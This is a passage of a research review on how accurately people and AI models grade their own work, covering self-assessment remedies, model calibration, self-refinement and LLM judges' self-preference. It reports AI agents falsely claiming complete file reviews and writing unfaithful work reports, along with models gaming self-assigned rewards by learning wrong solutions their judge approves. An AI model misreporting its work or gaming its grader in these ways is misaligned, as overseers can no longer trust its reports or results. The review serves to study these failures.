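| Missing knowledge | It accepts its own wrong answers mainly on questions it can't answer, and accepts the same wrong answers from others just as often. A correct reference answer helps, but hiding the author doesn't. |
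| Noise and general generosity | It overrates bad work the most, whoever made it. Any apparent favouritism disappears when the answers it compares are equally good. |
| Flattering motives | Its grades don't rise when the task seems more important to it or when it stands to gain from a high grade. |
| Commitment to an answer | It favours arguments for the answer it has already given, including arguments by others. |
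| Commitment to authorship | Its grade for the same text changes when a label names it as the author, even on questions it can answer. |

A single biased verdict can fit several of these predictions. Suppose a model calculates that the £100 investment grows to £200 and picks that answer over another model's £265. It may lack the knowledge to work out compound interest. To test whether authorship matters, a developer could show it the £200 answer under its own name, under another model's name and with no name. If the verdict stays the same, the label isn't the cause. If a worked solution then makes the model switch to £265, missing knowledge is the more likely explanation.

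## What makes people's self-grades more accurate?

If people misjudge their work because they lack knowledge, teaching them the subject should make their self-grades more accurate. If they are too attached to their own answers, disguising who wrote the answer or having someone else grade it should help more. Researchers have tried both approaches and several others, though seldom in large trials.

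In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets a remedy, so a clear difference between the groups afterwards is probably due to the remedy. In a before-and-after study, everyone grades their work, gets the remedy and grades the same work again. Their second grades may be more accurate simply because they have had longer to think. Meta-analyses can provide more indirect evidence by comparing studies that differ in some feature (a moderator), such as whether students had a rubric. These comparisons cover far more people, but the studies with a rubric may also have had easier tasks or better teachers.

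### Knowledge of the subject

The best trial is Kruger and Dunning's experiment with card puzzles. After ten minutes of training, given after the test, the weakest students could recognise nearly all their wrong answers, while untrained students with similar scores failed to notice most of theirs.

León and colleagues' meta-analysis also found that students who knew the subject better overrated themselves less, although Matt Browne, who summarised the study for teachers, notes that even they were not perfectly accurate. Falchikov and Boud's meta-analysis found that students in advanced courses agreed more closely with their teachers. This may be because they knew more, but they also had more experience of having their work marked, and some of the weakest students had probably dropped out.

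Part of the apparent effect of knowledge on self-grading accuracy may be statistical. Students who know more usually get higher marks, and high scorers overrate themselves less even when everyone is guessing. Kruger and Dunning's trial avoids this problem because the training came after the test.

### Training, practice and feedback

León and colleagues also found less overrating among students who received feedback and among those with more experience of self-assessment. In Li and Zhang's meta-analysis of language learners, training significantly affected the correlation between self-assessments and actual performance.

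Feedback may reduce overrating without improving the correlation. Suppose a student gives her three essays 80, 75 and 70, and her teacher gives them 60, 70 and 65. If she learns to subtract 10 points from her self-grades, her average bias falls to zero. She still thinks the first essay is her best, though her teacher thinks it is her worst. She would have to find out what is wrong with that essay to correct her ranking.

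Practice without feedback may not make self-grades more accurate. In *Are General Surgery Residents Accurate Assessors of Their Own Flexible Endoscopy Skills?* (2017), a randomised trial with 30 first-year surgical residents, one group had only practice between two tests on a colonoscopy simulator. That group improved on two of six performance measures but became worse at judging its own performance.

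Training can also raise people's opinion of their work without bringing that opinion closer to an expert's. In *Structured assessment of a cadaveric orthopedic surgical training program*, a small pilot study of trainee veterinary surgeons, the median self-rating rose from 17 to 25 out of 35 after the course. On average, the trainees' ratings did not differ significantly from the experts', but individual agreement was poor. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, was at most 0.18 between self-ratings and expert ratings. Measured against each of three experts separately, it was 0.31 to 0.40 for residents and 0 to 0.1 for the less experienced interns.

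Teachers could also tell students that accurate scoring matters. León and colleagues, whom Browne quotes, would like researchers to combine this message with self-assessment for learning, and found no study that had done so.

### Explicit criteria and rubrics

Some of the students in Madrid who overrated their essays said they had used different criteria from the instructor. A shared rubric should reduce this problem. It also replaces one large judgment with several small ones, whose random errors partly cancel out.

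The size of this second benefit follows from a standard formula. If one self-rating question has a reliability of $\rho$, the total of $k$ equally good questions has a reliability of

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Suppose a student's real opinion of her work would correlate with a perfect outside standard at 0.6, but a single question has a reliability of only 0.4. We would observe a correlation of about $0.6 \times \sqrt{0.4} = 0.38$. With ten such questions, the reliability rises to 0.87 and the observed correlation to 0.56. The correlation rises because her answers together express her opinion with less noise, even though she has no more insight into her work.

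Li and Zhang's results are consistent with this. The correlation varied significantly with the type of criteria, whether learners had criteria and in what form, the number of questions, and the reliability of the questionnaire. It did not vary significantly with the number of points on the rating scale or with whether learners assessed themselves before or after the test.

León and colleagues also tested criteria and rubrics, but they don't list either among the factors that reduced overrating. The two meta-analyses don't necessarily conflict, because rubrics differ in quality, and a rubric could help students put their work in the right order without making them less generous. The American seventh-graders who marked their science tests with a rubric got the order almost exactly right and still overrated themselves.

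A student also has to apply the rubric correctly. If she doesn't know what a clear opinion looks like, she can tick "clearly states an opinion" for an essay that has none. Andrade describes a procedure that makes careless ticking harder. Students underline a phrase in the rubric with a coloured pencil, then look for the passage in their draft that meets it and underline that in the same colour. If they can't find one, they write a reminder to add it. Andrade suspects that clear criteria and a chance to revise also make self-grades more accurate, but the experiments with this procedure measured how well the students wrote, not how accurately they graded themselves.

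### Watching a recording

A surgeon can't watch herself operate, and she may not remember every hesitation afterwards. A video of the operation should help her grade herself if she knows what good surgery looks like. If she doesn't, she may need to see a benchmark, a recorded performance of known quality.

*Video-based interventions to improve self-assessment accuracy among physicians* (Pattni, Scaffidi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine studies with 240 participants, about 90% of them doctors in postgraduate training. Five of the studies found that accuracy improved. By the reviewers' count, watching their own performance helped participants in two of the eight studies that tried it, and watching a benchmark performance helped in three of four.

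The two most informative before-and-after studies had opposite results. In *Improving the accuracy of self-assessment of practical clinical skills using video feedback* (2012), which is not in the review, 31 final-year medical students stitched a simulated wound and graded themselves. They graded the same performance again after watching a recording of it, and a third time after watching a benchmark that showed what earned full marks. In *Resident self-assessment of operative performance* (Ward, MacRae and colleagues, 2003), 26 senior surgical residents performed a keyhole operation for acid reflux on a pig and graded themselves at the same three points, with four recorded performances as benchmarks.

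The table shows these two studies and three from the review. The numbers are correlations with experts' grades, where available.

| Participants | Design | After own video | After benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 medical students, stitching | Before and after | .48 to .49 | .49 to .83 |
| 26 senior surgical residents, reflux operation | Before and after | .50 to .63 | No change |
| 50 family medicine residents, difficult conversations with patients | Before and after | Not tested | Significant rise from .38 |
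| 30 first-year surgical residents, colonoscopy simulator | Randomised trial | No improvement | Better on 2 of 6 measures |
| 51 novices, endoscopy simulator | Randomised trial | No significant change | No change in median error |

Pattni and colleagues suggest that experience explains the difference. Senior residents already know what a good operation looks like, so they learn little from a benchmark, but a recording lets them see what they did. Medical students don't learn what full marks require by repeatedly watching themselves stitch. This fits the idea that missing knowledge causes much of the error. But the two studies also differed in the task and the benchmarks, and nobody has randomly assigned both novices and experts to each kind of video.

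The rise from .49 to .83 is the largest in any of these studies, but it probably overstates how much a benchmark improves people's insight into their own work. Everyone in the study watched the benchmark last, so some of the improvement may come from grading the same performance for the third time. A benchmark also gives everyone the same idea of what 30 out of 30 means. Before seeing it, two students with the same opinion of their stitches might have given themselves 18 and 25 points. Once they agree on the scale, their grades will correlate better with the experts' and be more useful to a teacher, even if the students notice no new mistakes.

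The senior residents' rise from .50 to .63 looks modest partly because the experts disagreed with each other (their reliability was .66). Applying the formula for unreliable experts would raise the two correlations to as much as .62 and .78.

### What the randomised trials add

In the colonoscopy trial, residents watched their own performance, watched an expert or only practised. Only those who watched an expert became significantly better at judging themselves, and only on two of the six measures, total time and how efficiently they had examined the bowel. The result supports benchmarks only weakly, because with 18 comparisons (three groups on six measures) we would expect about one significant change by luck alone.

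Pattni and colleagues also count the trial with 51 novices as a success for benchmark videos. After the videos, the group that had watched only a benchmark judged its performance more accurately than the group that had watched both a benchmark and its own recording. But that isn't evidence that the benchmark helped, because the first group had also been more accurate beforehand. Its median error stayed at 5.7 percentage points, while the other group's rose from 11.4 to 14.3.

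The novices then performed two more procedures and graded those. By the last one, the benchmark group's median error had risen to 14.3 points, while the median error of the group with both videos had fallen to 6.4. The researchers suggest that novices need time to absorb two videos. However, the groups did not differ significantly on the last procedure, and every group had at least one video, so practice alone might have produced the same changes.

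Most of the studies in which people watched only themselves were too small to rule out a useful effect. In one, nine surgical residents watched recordings of their operations with a supervisor seven to ten days later and continued to underrate themselves. In another, 15 emergency medicine residents all received spoken feedback on how they had inserted a catheter, and a randomly chosen group also watched a recording, which made no significant difference. In a third, 22 neurology residents practised telling a patient about a fatal nerve disease. They overrated themselves, and watching the conversation did not change that.

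Dunning's resuscitation class example is more encouraging, since 14 more of the students who had failed realised it after watching themselves. But pass or fail is a coarser judgment than a score on a 30-point scale, and this was another before-and-after comparison.

### Ratings from several colleagues

Averaging ratings from several colleagues gives a more reliable standard for checking self-grades. In the study of orthopaedic residents, agreement between single supervisors was only 0.27. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average rating from eight such supervisors would have a reliability of about 0.75. The self-grades of a resident who judged himself perfectly would then be expected to correlate at about 0.86 with that average, compared with 0.52 with a single supervisor's ratings.

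This calculation assumes that the supervisors make independent mistakes. If none of them sees how a resident treats nurses, adding more supervisors won't reveal it. Asking people in different roles can help. At Johns Hopkins, nurses rated the weakest surgical residents much lower than the senior doctors did.

It is less clear whether seeing such ratings makes people grade themselves more accurately afterwards. We can't tell from Lipsett and colleagues' study, because it was a retrospective analysis of the Johns Hopkins ratings and had no comparison group of unrated residents. Colleagues' ratings are a form of feedback, which the students' meta-analysis links to less overrating, but a resident can also decide that a nurse's low rating is wrong.

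### Hiding the author

Journals and universities often hide authors' names from the people who judge their work, a practice called blinding. Researchers have mostly tested it on people who grade others.

One of the largest trials took place at the journal *Functional Ecology* between 2019 and 2022. All authors submitted papers without names, and the journal added a title page with the authors' details to a random half. It received 3,739 papers and sent 1,432 of them to reviewers. According to *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* (2023), when reviewers did not know who the authors were, papers received lower ratings on average and editors were less likely to invite a revision.

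When reviewers could see authors' names, papers did much better if their first authors lived in richer countries or countries with better English. This gap nearly disappeared when the names were hidden, but the differences between male and female authors did not change.

Names can therefore influence a grade even when the work stays the same. The trial can't show whether the blinded ratings were closer to the papers' true quality, because it didn't measure quality separately. It may also underestimate the influence of names. Before the trial began, the editors warned in Functional Ecology's *Single vs double-blind peer review* (2019) that ecologists can often guess who wrote a paper from the species or place it studies.

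Blinding also has to be compulsory to work well, because authors from richer and English-speaking countries, who gain most from showing their names, are the least likely to hide them voluntarily. After the trial, the publisher decided to make blinding mandatory across its journals, according to the British Ecological Society's *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds three-year trial*.

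Fame can have a similar effect. *Pandora's Box* describes an experiment in which University of Innsbruck researchers asked economists to review a paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with 54,000 citations, and his former student Sabiou Inoua, who had 42. When the invitation named only Smith, 38.5% agreed, compared with 28.5% when it named only Inoua and 30.7% when it named nobody. The researchers then randomly assigned reviewers who had agreed without seeing a name to read a version that named only Smith, only Inoua or nobody. The version with Smith's name received the highest marks.

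### Can people be blind to their own work?

People usually recognise their own essays, so removing the name doesn't hide who wrote them. Trouche and colleagues came closest to hiding this, by presenting people's own arguments to them as someone else's. People then rejected more of their bad arguments than their good ones. But the experiments required deception and used only short answers to logic problems, and about half the participants still said they had noticed the swap. Fear of losing their payment doesn't seem to have kept the others quiet. When the researchers promised some participants that they would be paid regardless of their answer, 48% reported noticing, compared with 44% of those who received no such promise.

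Waiting before grading your own work may make the grade more accurate, but the video studies offer no support for this. Writers often put a draft away for a week before rereading it, which may help because once they forget what they meant to write, they have to rely on what they actually wrote. Pattni and colleagues report that three of their nine studies had a delay of up to ten days between the task and the video. One of those three found an improvement, compared with four of the six without a delay. This is a poor test, because no study compared the same task with and without a delay.

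A more reliable substitute is to have another person grade the answer, since they have no attachment to it and didn't make the same mistake. But that person needs to know the subject. In Kruger and Dunning's grammar experiment, the weakest students were also worse at grading their classmates. Getting a grade from someone else also doesn't necessarily make the author's own grade more accurate.

### Learning more without grading better

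Many teachers use self-assessment to help students learn, and it can do that even if their self-grades stay inaccurate. Suppose a student gives her draft a 70 and her teacher would give it a 60. She checks it against a list of criteria, adds a missing counterargument and gives the new version an 80. If the teacher gives it a 70, her work has improved by 10 points, but she still overrates it by 10.

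Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of self-assessment on academic performance and the role of explicitness*, combined 26 studies of self-assessment in higher education. Self-assessment raised performance by 0.455 standard deviations on average, or about 4.6 points if marks have a standard deviation of 10. The effect was 0.664 when students also received feedback from other people, and 0.213 when they did not. Feedback may not explain the whole gap, because the studies that included it may have differed in other ways. These figures measure gains in performance and don't show whether students became better judges of their work.

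The colonoscopy trial measured both outcomes in the same people:

| Group | Measures on which performance improved | Measures on which self-judgment improved |
|---|---|---|
| Practice only | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Own video and practice | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Expert video and practice | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

Residents who watched themselves improved their technique as broadly as those who watched an expert, but became no better at judging it.

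Andrade argues that researchers should spend less time on accuracy and more on how self-assessment helps people learn. Andrade also cites nine studies as evidence that self-grades are fairly accurate when students use them to learn. But in one of the nine, the stitching study, students' grades were only moderately accurate until they saw the benchmark. León and colleagues also found more overrating when self-assessment was meant to help students learn. Helping students learn may be a good reason to use self-assessment, but that purpose doesn't seem to be enough to make the grades accurate.

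### Which remedies have the best evidence?

This ranking is a judgment of how strong the evidence is that each remedy makes self-grades more accurate. It leaves out effects on learning and on grades for other people's work.

| Rank | Remedy | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teaching the subject | A randomised trial with card puzzles, supported by moderators in two meta-analyses | The training was close to an answer key |
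| 2 | Feedback and training in self-assessment | Moderators in two meta-analyses | Studies with and without them may differ in other ways |
| 3 | Benchmark performances | Gains in one small randomised trial and two before-and-after studies | No gain for senior residents, and no clear gain in a second trial |
| 4 | Criteria and rubrics | Moderators in the meta-analysis of language learners | Not among the factors linked to less overrating in the largest review of graded work |
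| 5 | Disguising people's own work as someone else's | Two experiments with short arguments | Requires deception, and about half of people notice |
| 6 | Watching one's own performance | Gains in two of eight studies | Most studies were very small |
| 7 | Ratings from several colleagues, or a delay before grading | Indirect evidence only | No direct test of either on later self-grades |

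## Can an AI model tell when its own answer is wrong?

Language models can estimate, with some accuracy, whether their own answers are right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models answer a question, then reread the answer and estimate the probability that it was true. They found these estimates encouraging, and the estimates improved when a model first considered many of its own attempts at the question. But *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) showed that models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, such as the result of running their code. The two findings are compatible because a model can estimate that an answer is 60% likely to be right without identifying the step that might be wrong.

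### Confidence in short answers

On short questions, the best models now state their confidence about as accurately as one human volunteer did. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. Some were practically impossible to answer, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores among the models, 0.103 each. The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

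The near-tie probably makes the models look better at judging their own answers than they are, because the Brier score also rewards getting more answers right. Gemini answered 82.7% of the questions correctly and the volunteer 70.5%. If each had given that percentage as their confidence on every question, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and the volunteer 0.208. The volunteer's question-by-question judgments cut that score in half, while Gemini's cut its score by a little over a quarter.

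Models often state high confidence in wrong answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies on question-answering tasks for agents, which are models that work in several steps and use tools. The models stated a confidence for 167 wrong answers, and in 120 of those cases (72%) it was at least 80 out of 100. Under a provisional rescoring that counted fewer answers as wrong, the share was about 50%.

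Much of this overconfidence seems to come from post-training, in which developers turn a model that continues text into one that follows instructions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six models before and after post-training, using the probabilities the models assigned to each option in a multiple-choice test. The average calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.22. Post-training accounted for 0.13 of the increase, and the chat format for the other 0.03. The models also became slightly more accurate.

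### Judging a finished piece of work

Models are much worse at judging a long piece of work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult repairs to real software. A second copy of the same model then reviewed each repair and estimated the probability that it worked. The reviewer could read the code but not run it. The researchers also asked for estimates before any work began and, in another version, told the reviewer to look for bugs.

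| Model | Repairs that worked | Reviewer's mean estimate | AUROC before work | AUROC of reviewer | AUROC when looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The reviewers overestimated success by 34 to 55 points, similar to the 41 points by which NeurIPS authors overestimated their chances of acceptance. They were also barely better than chance at separating good repairs from bad ones. Seeing the finished repair didn't help and may have hurt, although with 100 tasks the differences in AUROC could be due to chance. The reviewing copies hadn't written the repairs in the same conversation, so attachment to their own earlier words can't explain most of the error.

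Looking for bugs sometimes exposed a real problem. In one case, a repair that turned out to fail added a single line to make a book identifier available. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs found that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave it a 25% chance.

For GPT-5.2 Codex, however, the instruction lowered estimates about as much for repairs that worked (11 points on average) as for repairs that didn't (12 points). A developer could get better calibration by using a formula to lower all the ordinary estimates. For Claude and Gemini, estimates fell further for failed repairs than for successful ones, but the evidence that this was more than chance is weak.

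Coding agents can usually run tests, which should make self-grading easier, but an agent that misunderstands a task may write a test with the same misunderstanding. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), 59% of failed first attempts by ten models came after the agent had run tests and they had passed. Other failures were easier to avoid. In at least 43 of a sample of 300 failures, a test that failed in the final grading had already failed in the agent's own test output.

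### Predicting success in advance

A model's predictions of its own success show whether it can distinguish hard tasks from easy ones, though they aren't self-grades. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated, before starting, how likely they were to complete command-line tasks. The most overconfident model, Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated its success by 38 and 41 points on two sets of tasks, and the least overconfident, GLM-5.2, by 13 and 15.

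Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tried much harder problems. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved problems from geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, and state its probability of settling each one, which had to be at least 50%. The researchers excluded problems that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The average stated probability was 62%, but the model solved only nine of the 87, or 10%.

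The design exaggerates the model's overconfidence about conjectures in general, because selecting problems with high estimates favours estimates that are too high. The estimates were still useful for choosing problems. The model solved four of the 17 it had rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.71, but with only nine successes, the true value could plausibly be between about 0.52 and 0.91.

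Some models become more cautious after they fail. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models nine programming contracts in a row that each paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that a model could solve about half of them. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. But Sonnet's AUROC didn't improve, so it had learned to turn down more work without getting better at recognising which work to turn down.

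### The self-correction blind spot

When a model fails to correct a mistake, it may lack the knowledge to recognise it, or it may never check. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tried to separate these explanations by planting the same error in two places. In one condition, the model's own reply to "What is 1 + 1?" already began with "The answer is 3", and the model continued from there. In the other, the user's message contained both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replied to it. If $A_{\text{own}}$ and $A_{\text{user}}$ are the shares of cases in which the model reaches the right answer, then

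$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}$$

Tsui tested 14 non-reasoning models and found an average blind spot of 64.5% for errors in their own replies. For example, a model that recovers from 80 of 100 errors in users' messages, but from only 28 of the same errors in its own replies, has a blind spot of 65%. The errors ranged from trivial sums to faulty steps in longer solutions. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, had a small blind spot or even a negative one.

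Three changes narrowed the gap considerably:

| Change | Average reduction in the blind spot |
|---|---|
| Adding the word "Wait" after the error | 89.3% |
| Training a small Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples that include corrections | 76.0% |
| Training two Llama models on 600,000 such examples | 84.1% |

Adding "Wait" raised one model (Qwen3-14B) from 12% right answers to 87%, about the same as in its reasoning mode, so it clearly had the knowledge. Tsui traces the problem to training data. Ordinary collections of example answers show polished work, and the typical example contains no "wait", "but" or "however". Two large collections of reasoning examples have medians of 30 and 170 such words per example.

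Part of the blind spot may be a failure to start checking, rather than favouritism. A model has to reply to a user's message, but it can stop after writing "The answer is 3" itself. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of who wrote the text from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. A failure to start checking would also explain why a single word has such a large effect.

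Models may also find planted errors easier to spot than their own. When Tsui presented models' own uncorrected mistakes as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. We can't tell whether they missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge or because they again failed to use it. Missing knowledge is therefore a plausible explanation for many natural errors, and attributing the text to another speaker does little to help models catch them.

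Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made the two conditions more alike by asking for a confidence rating in both. They showed six models an answer, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer was presented as the model's own, depending on how they asked. Calibration error fell when the answer was presented as the user's.

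That improvement could come from lower confidence overall, even if the model got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong, and many were ones the model would never have chosen. With so many wrong answers, anything that lowers confidence across the board improves calibration.

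### When a model revises by its own score

Developers often use self-grades to decide which draft of an answer to keep. Suppose a model writes four drafts that all deserve a 6 out of 10, and grades them 5, 6, 6 and 8. If it keeps the draft with the highest grade, that grade is two points too high.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Pride and Prejudice* using self-refinement, where a model answers, criticises and scores its answer, and then revises it. They accepted a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. Scores run from −25 to 0, where 0 means no errors. One example is a Yoruba sentence about four-month-old mice that no longer have diabetes. GPT-4 translated it as a sentence about four rats that had developed diabetes.

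| Version | Main changes | Human score | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First translation | | −11 | −11 |
| First revision | "At this point" becomes "Currently", "added" becomes "clarified" | −12 | −10 |
| Second revision | "Currently" becomes "Presently", "clarified" becomes "elaborated" | −11 | 0 |

The mice are still rats and still have diabetes, but GPT-4's score has risen from −11 to a perfect 0.

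After ten rounds of refinement on Yoruba translations, average bias had grown from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4 and from 9.6 to 17.6 for Google's Gemini. The human scores, which came from a single graduate student, showed no measurable improvement, and neither did an automatic comparison with reference translations. Selection can also inflate self-grades without any refinement. When LLaMA2-7B wrote 32 translations and Xu and colleagues kept the one it rated highest, its bias was 20.9 points, compared with 8.8 when it wrote only one.

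These models are long out of date, but newer ones also gained little from revising without feedback. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems, mostly in fields such as mathematics, law and the humanities, and scored the answers against checklists. Over five rounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by only 1.8 points, to about 31%. When the researchers told models which checklist items they had missed, most large models scored above 90%. So the models could fix problems once they knew about them, but the comparison favors outside feedback, because the feedback listed exactly what the scoring would check.

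Revision can make answers worse. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B gradually fell as it revised its answers. Accuracy rose steadily when the model solved each problem several times from scratch and the researchers took the most common answer. Seeing a wrong draft seems to make the model more likely to repeat the same mistake.

### Training on self-grades

The effects can be larger when self-grades change the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and a program adjusts it to make high-reward answers more likely. The reward usually depends on a known correct answer. Without one, developers can reward whichever answer the model gives most often.

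Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and answers 12 five times and 15 three times. The program rewards 12. After enough training, the model answers 12 every time, and the share of its attempts that earn a reward has risen from 5/8 to 1. If the correct answer is 15, the model's accuracy has fallen from 3/8 to 0.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared several methods that train a model on rewards it assigns itself. They found that all of them make the model more likely to give the answers it already favours. Accuracy rises at first if those answers are mostly right, but later falls. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a sudden jump in the self-assigned reward coincided with a collapse in accuracy on new problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes a run in which the accuracy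 of the model's attempts fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while its reward rose.

Asking the model to judge its solutions directly has a similar weakness. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model eventually learned to write wrong solutions that it would approve. Supplying the true answer for 1% of the problems prevented this.

Self-graded training doesn't always fail. He and colleagues avoided collapse by training on small sets of problems, and *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reports that initially confident models never collapse, even in much longer training. In *RLSR* (2025), a small Qwen model that judged its own solutions to integrals kept improving, even though it wrongly accepted or rejected about 10% of them. Integrals may suit this method because they are easier to check than to find, as differentiating a correct answer gives back the original function.

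### Do models admit what they didn't do?

An agent usually writes a report when it finishes a long task, and a statement like "I reviewed every file" is in effect a passing grade for its own work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models by asking them to review collections of files and comparing their reports with the record of what they had opened. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. Of the reports on those runs, 53% claimed a complete review, 27% didn't mention the unread files, and 20% admitted to them.

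An agent needed no specialist knowledge to report correctly whether it had opened every file, because it had access to the record of opened files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed more of the defects the researchers had planted, 58% compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

Smyth and colleagues built demanding tasks because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) used small programming tasks and found that agents rarely took a shortcut and then reported the job as done. Ordinary work seems to fall in between. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim about the work in 37% of them.

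One possible cause is that training rewards answers that look finished. If a grader can't see that the agent skipped a file, admitting it can only lower the reward. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described a way to remove this penalty. After its answer, the model writes a separate report, called a confession, about any instructions it broke or shortcuts it took. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A version of GPT-5 trained this way often confessed to failings that its answers had concealed, and the training made its confessions modestly more honest.

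The method depends on a grader that can recognise an honest confession, and it doesn't stop the model from taking the shortcut. It can reveal that a model skipped a file, but not an error the model fails to detect, such as using the wrong formula for compound interest.

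## Do AI judges favour their own answers when quality is held equal?

Developers often have an LLM judge compare answers from several models, including its own, to find out which model is best. If the judge mostly picks its own answers, it may be biased, or its answers may really be better.

Suppose model A answers 90% of questions correctly and model B 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only A is right on 36% of the questions, and only B is right on 6%. A fair judge that calls the rest ties will prefer A's answers six times as often as B's. If A is the judge, it will look heavily biased towards its own answers even though all its verdicts are correct.

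Self-preference therefore means only a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output by others. To measure it, researchers have to hold quality equal. They have done this in several ways, with very different results.

### Early claims

Zheng and colleagues raised this problem in 2023 and called it "self-enhancement bias". In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then compared its own summaries with those of the others, without being told who wrote them.

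If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agreed about quality, the probabilities they gave to their own summaries being better would add up to 1. For example, if GPT-4 gave its own summary 0.7, GPT-3.5 would give its own 0.3. The actual sums were higher than 1, so both models must have preferred their own summary for at least some articles.

This shows that the models disagreed, but not which of them was wrong. A model presumably writes the kind of summary it rates highly, so two judges with different preferences could produce the same result even if authorship had no effect on their ratings. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that they had not controlled for quality. The verdicts were also unstable. When they swapped the order of the two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its preference 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%.

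### When the judge's own answer is wrong

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and small programming tasks, whose answers a program can check. Each of eleven judges compared its own answers with those of the same seven models, again with names hidden and each pair shown in both orders.

The researchers were most interested in harmful self-preference, which is a judge choosing its own answer when that answer is objectively the worse one. They measured it as

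$$\frac{\text{pairs in which the judge picks its own wrong answer}}{\text{pairs in which only the other model's answer is right}}$$

and averaged the result over the seven opponents. For Qwen2.5-72B, one of the strongest judges, the rate was 86% in mathematics and 73% on the multiple-choice questions. Stronger models tended to have higher rates.

Yet when this model preferred its own answer in mathematics and only one of the two answers was right, its own was right 97% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs with one right answer each, and it wrote the right answer in 95 of them. If it picks its own answer in 94 of those 95 pairs and in four of the other five, its harmful self-preference is four out of five, or 80%. But it was correct in 94 of the 98 pairs where it chose its own answer, or about 96%.

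Overall averages can hide harmful self-preference completely. Let $a$ be the share of comparisons that the judge's answer deserves to win, $h$ the average probability that it votes for itself when it deserves to lose, and $l$ the same probability when it deserves to win. Its average bias is then

$$(1-a)\,h - a\,(1-l)$$

With $a = 0.8$, $h = 0.6$ and $l = 0.85$, both terms are 0.12 and the bias is zero. The judge votes for itself 80% of the time, as often as it should, but it votes for most of its losing answers.

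We might expect a rate of 86% from any judge that checks an answer by solving the problem again. If it made a mistake the first time, it will probably repeat the mistake and reject the right answer. It might also accept the same wrong answer from any other model, but we can't tell from Chen and colleagues' measure, because the wrong answer is always the judge's own.

### Someone else's wrong answer

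Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing comparison. Suppose a judge has calculated that the £100 investment grows to £200, and has to compare this with the correct answer of £265. It votes for its own answer with a probability of 60%. The researchers then replace its answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge votes for that one with a probability of 55%, only 5 points are self-preference. In general,

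$$\Delta = s(\text{own wrong answer}) - s(\text{another model's wrong answer})$$

where $s$ is the probability that the judge votes for that answer over the same better one. In open-ended tasks, where no answer is strictly wrong, other LLMs decided which answer was worse.

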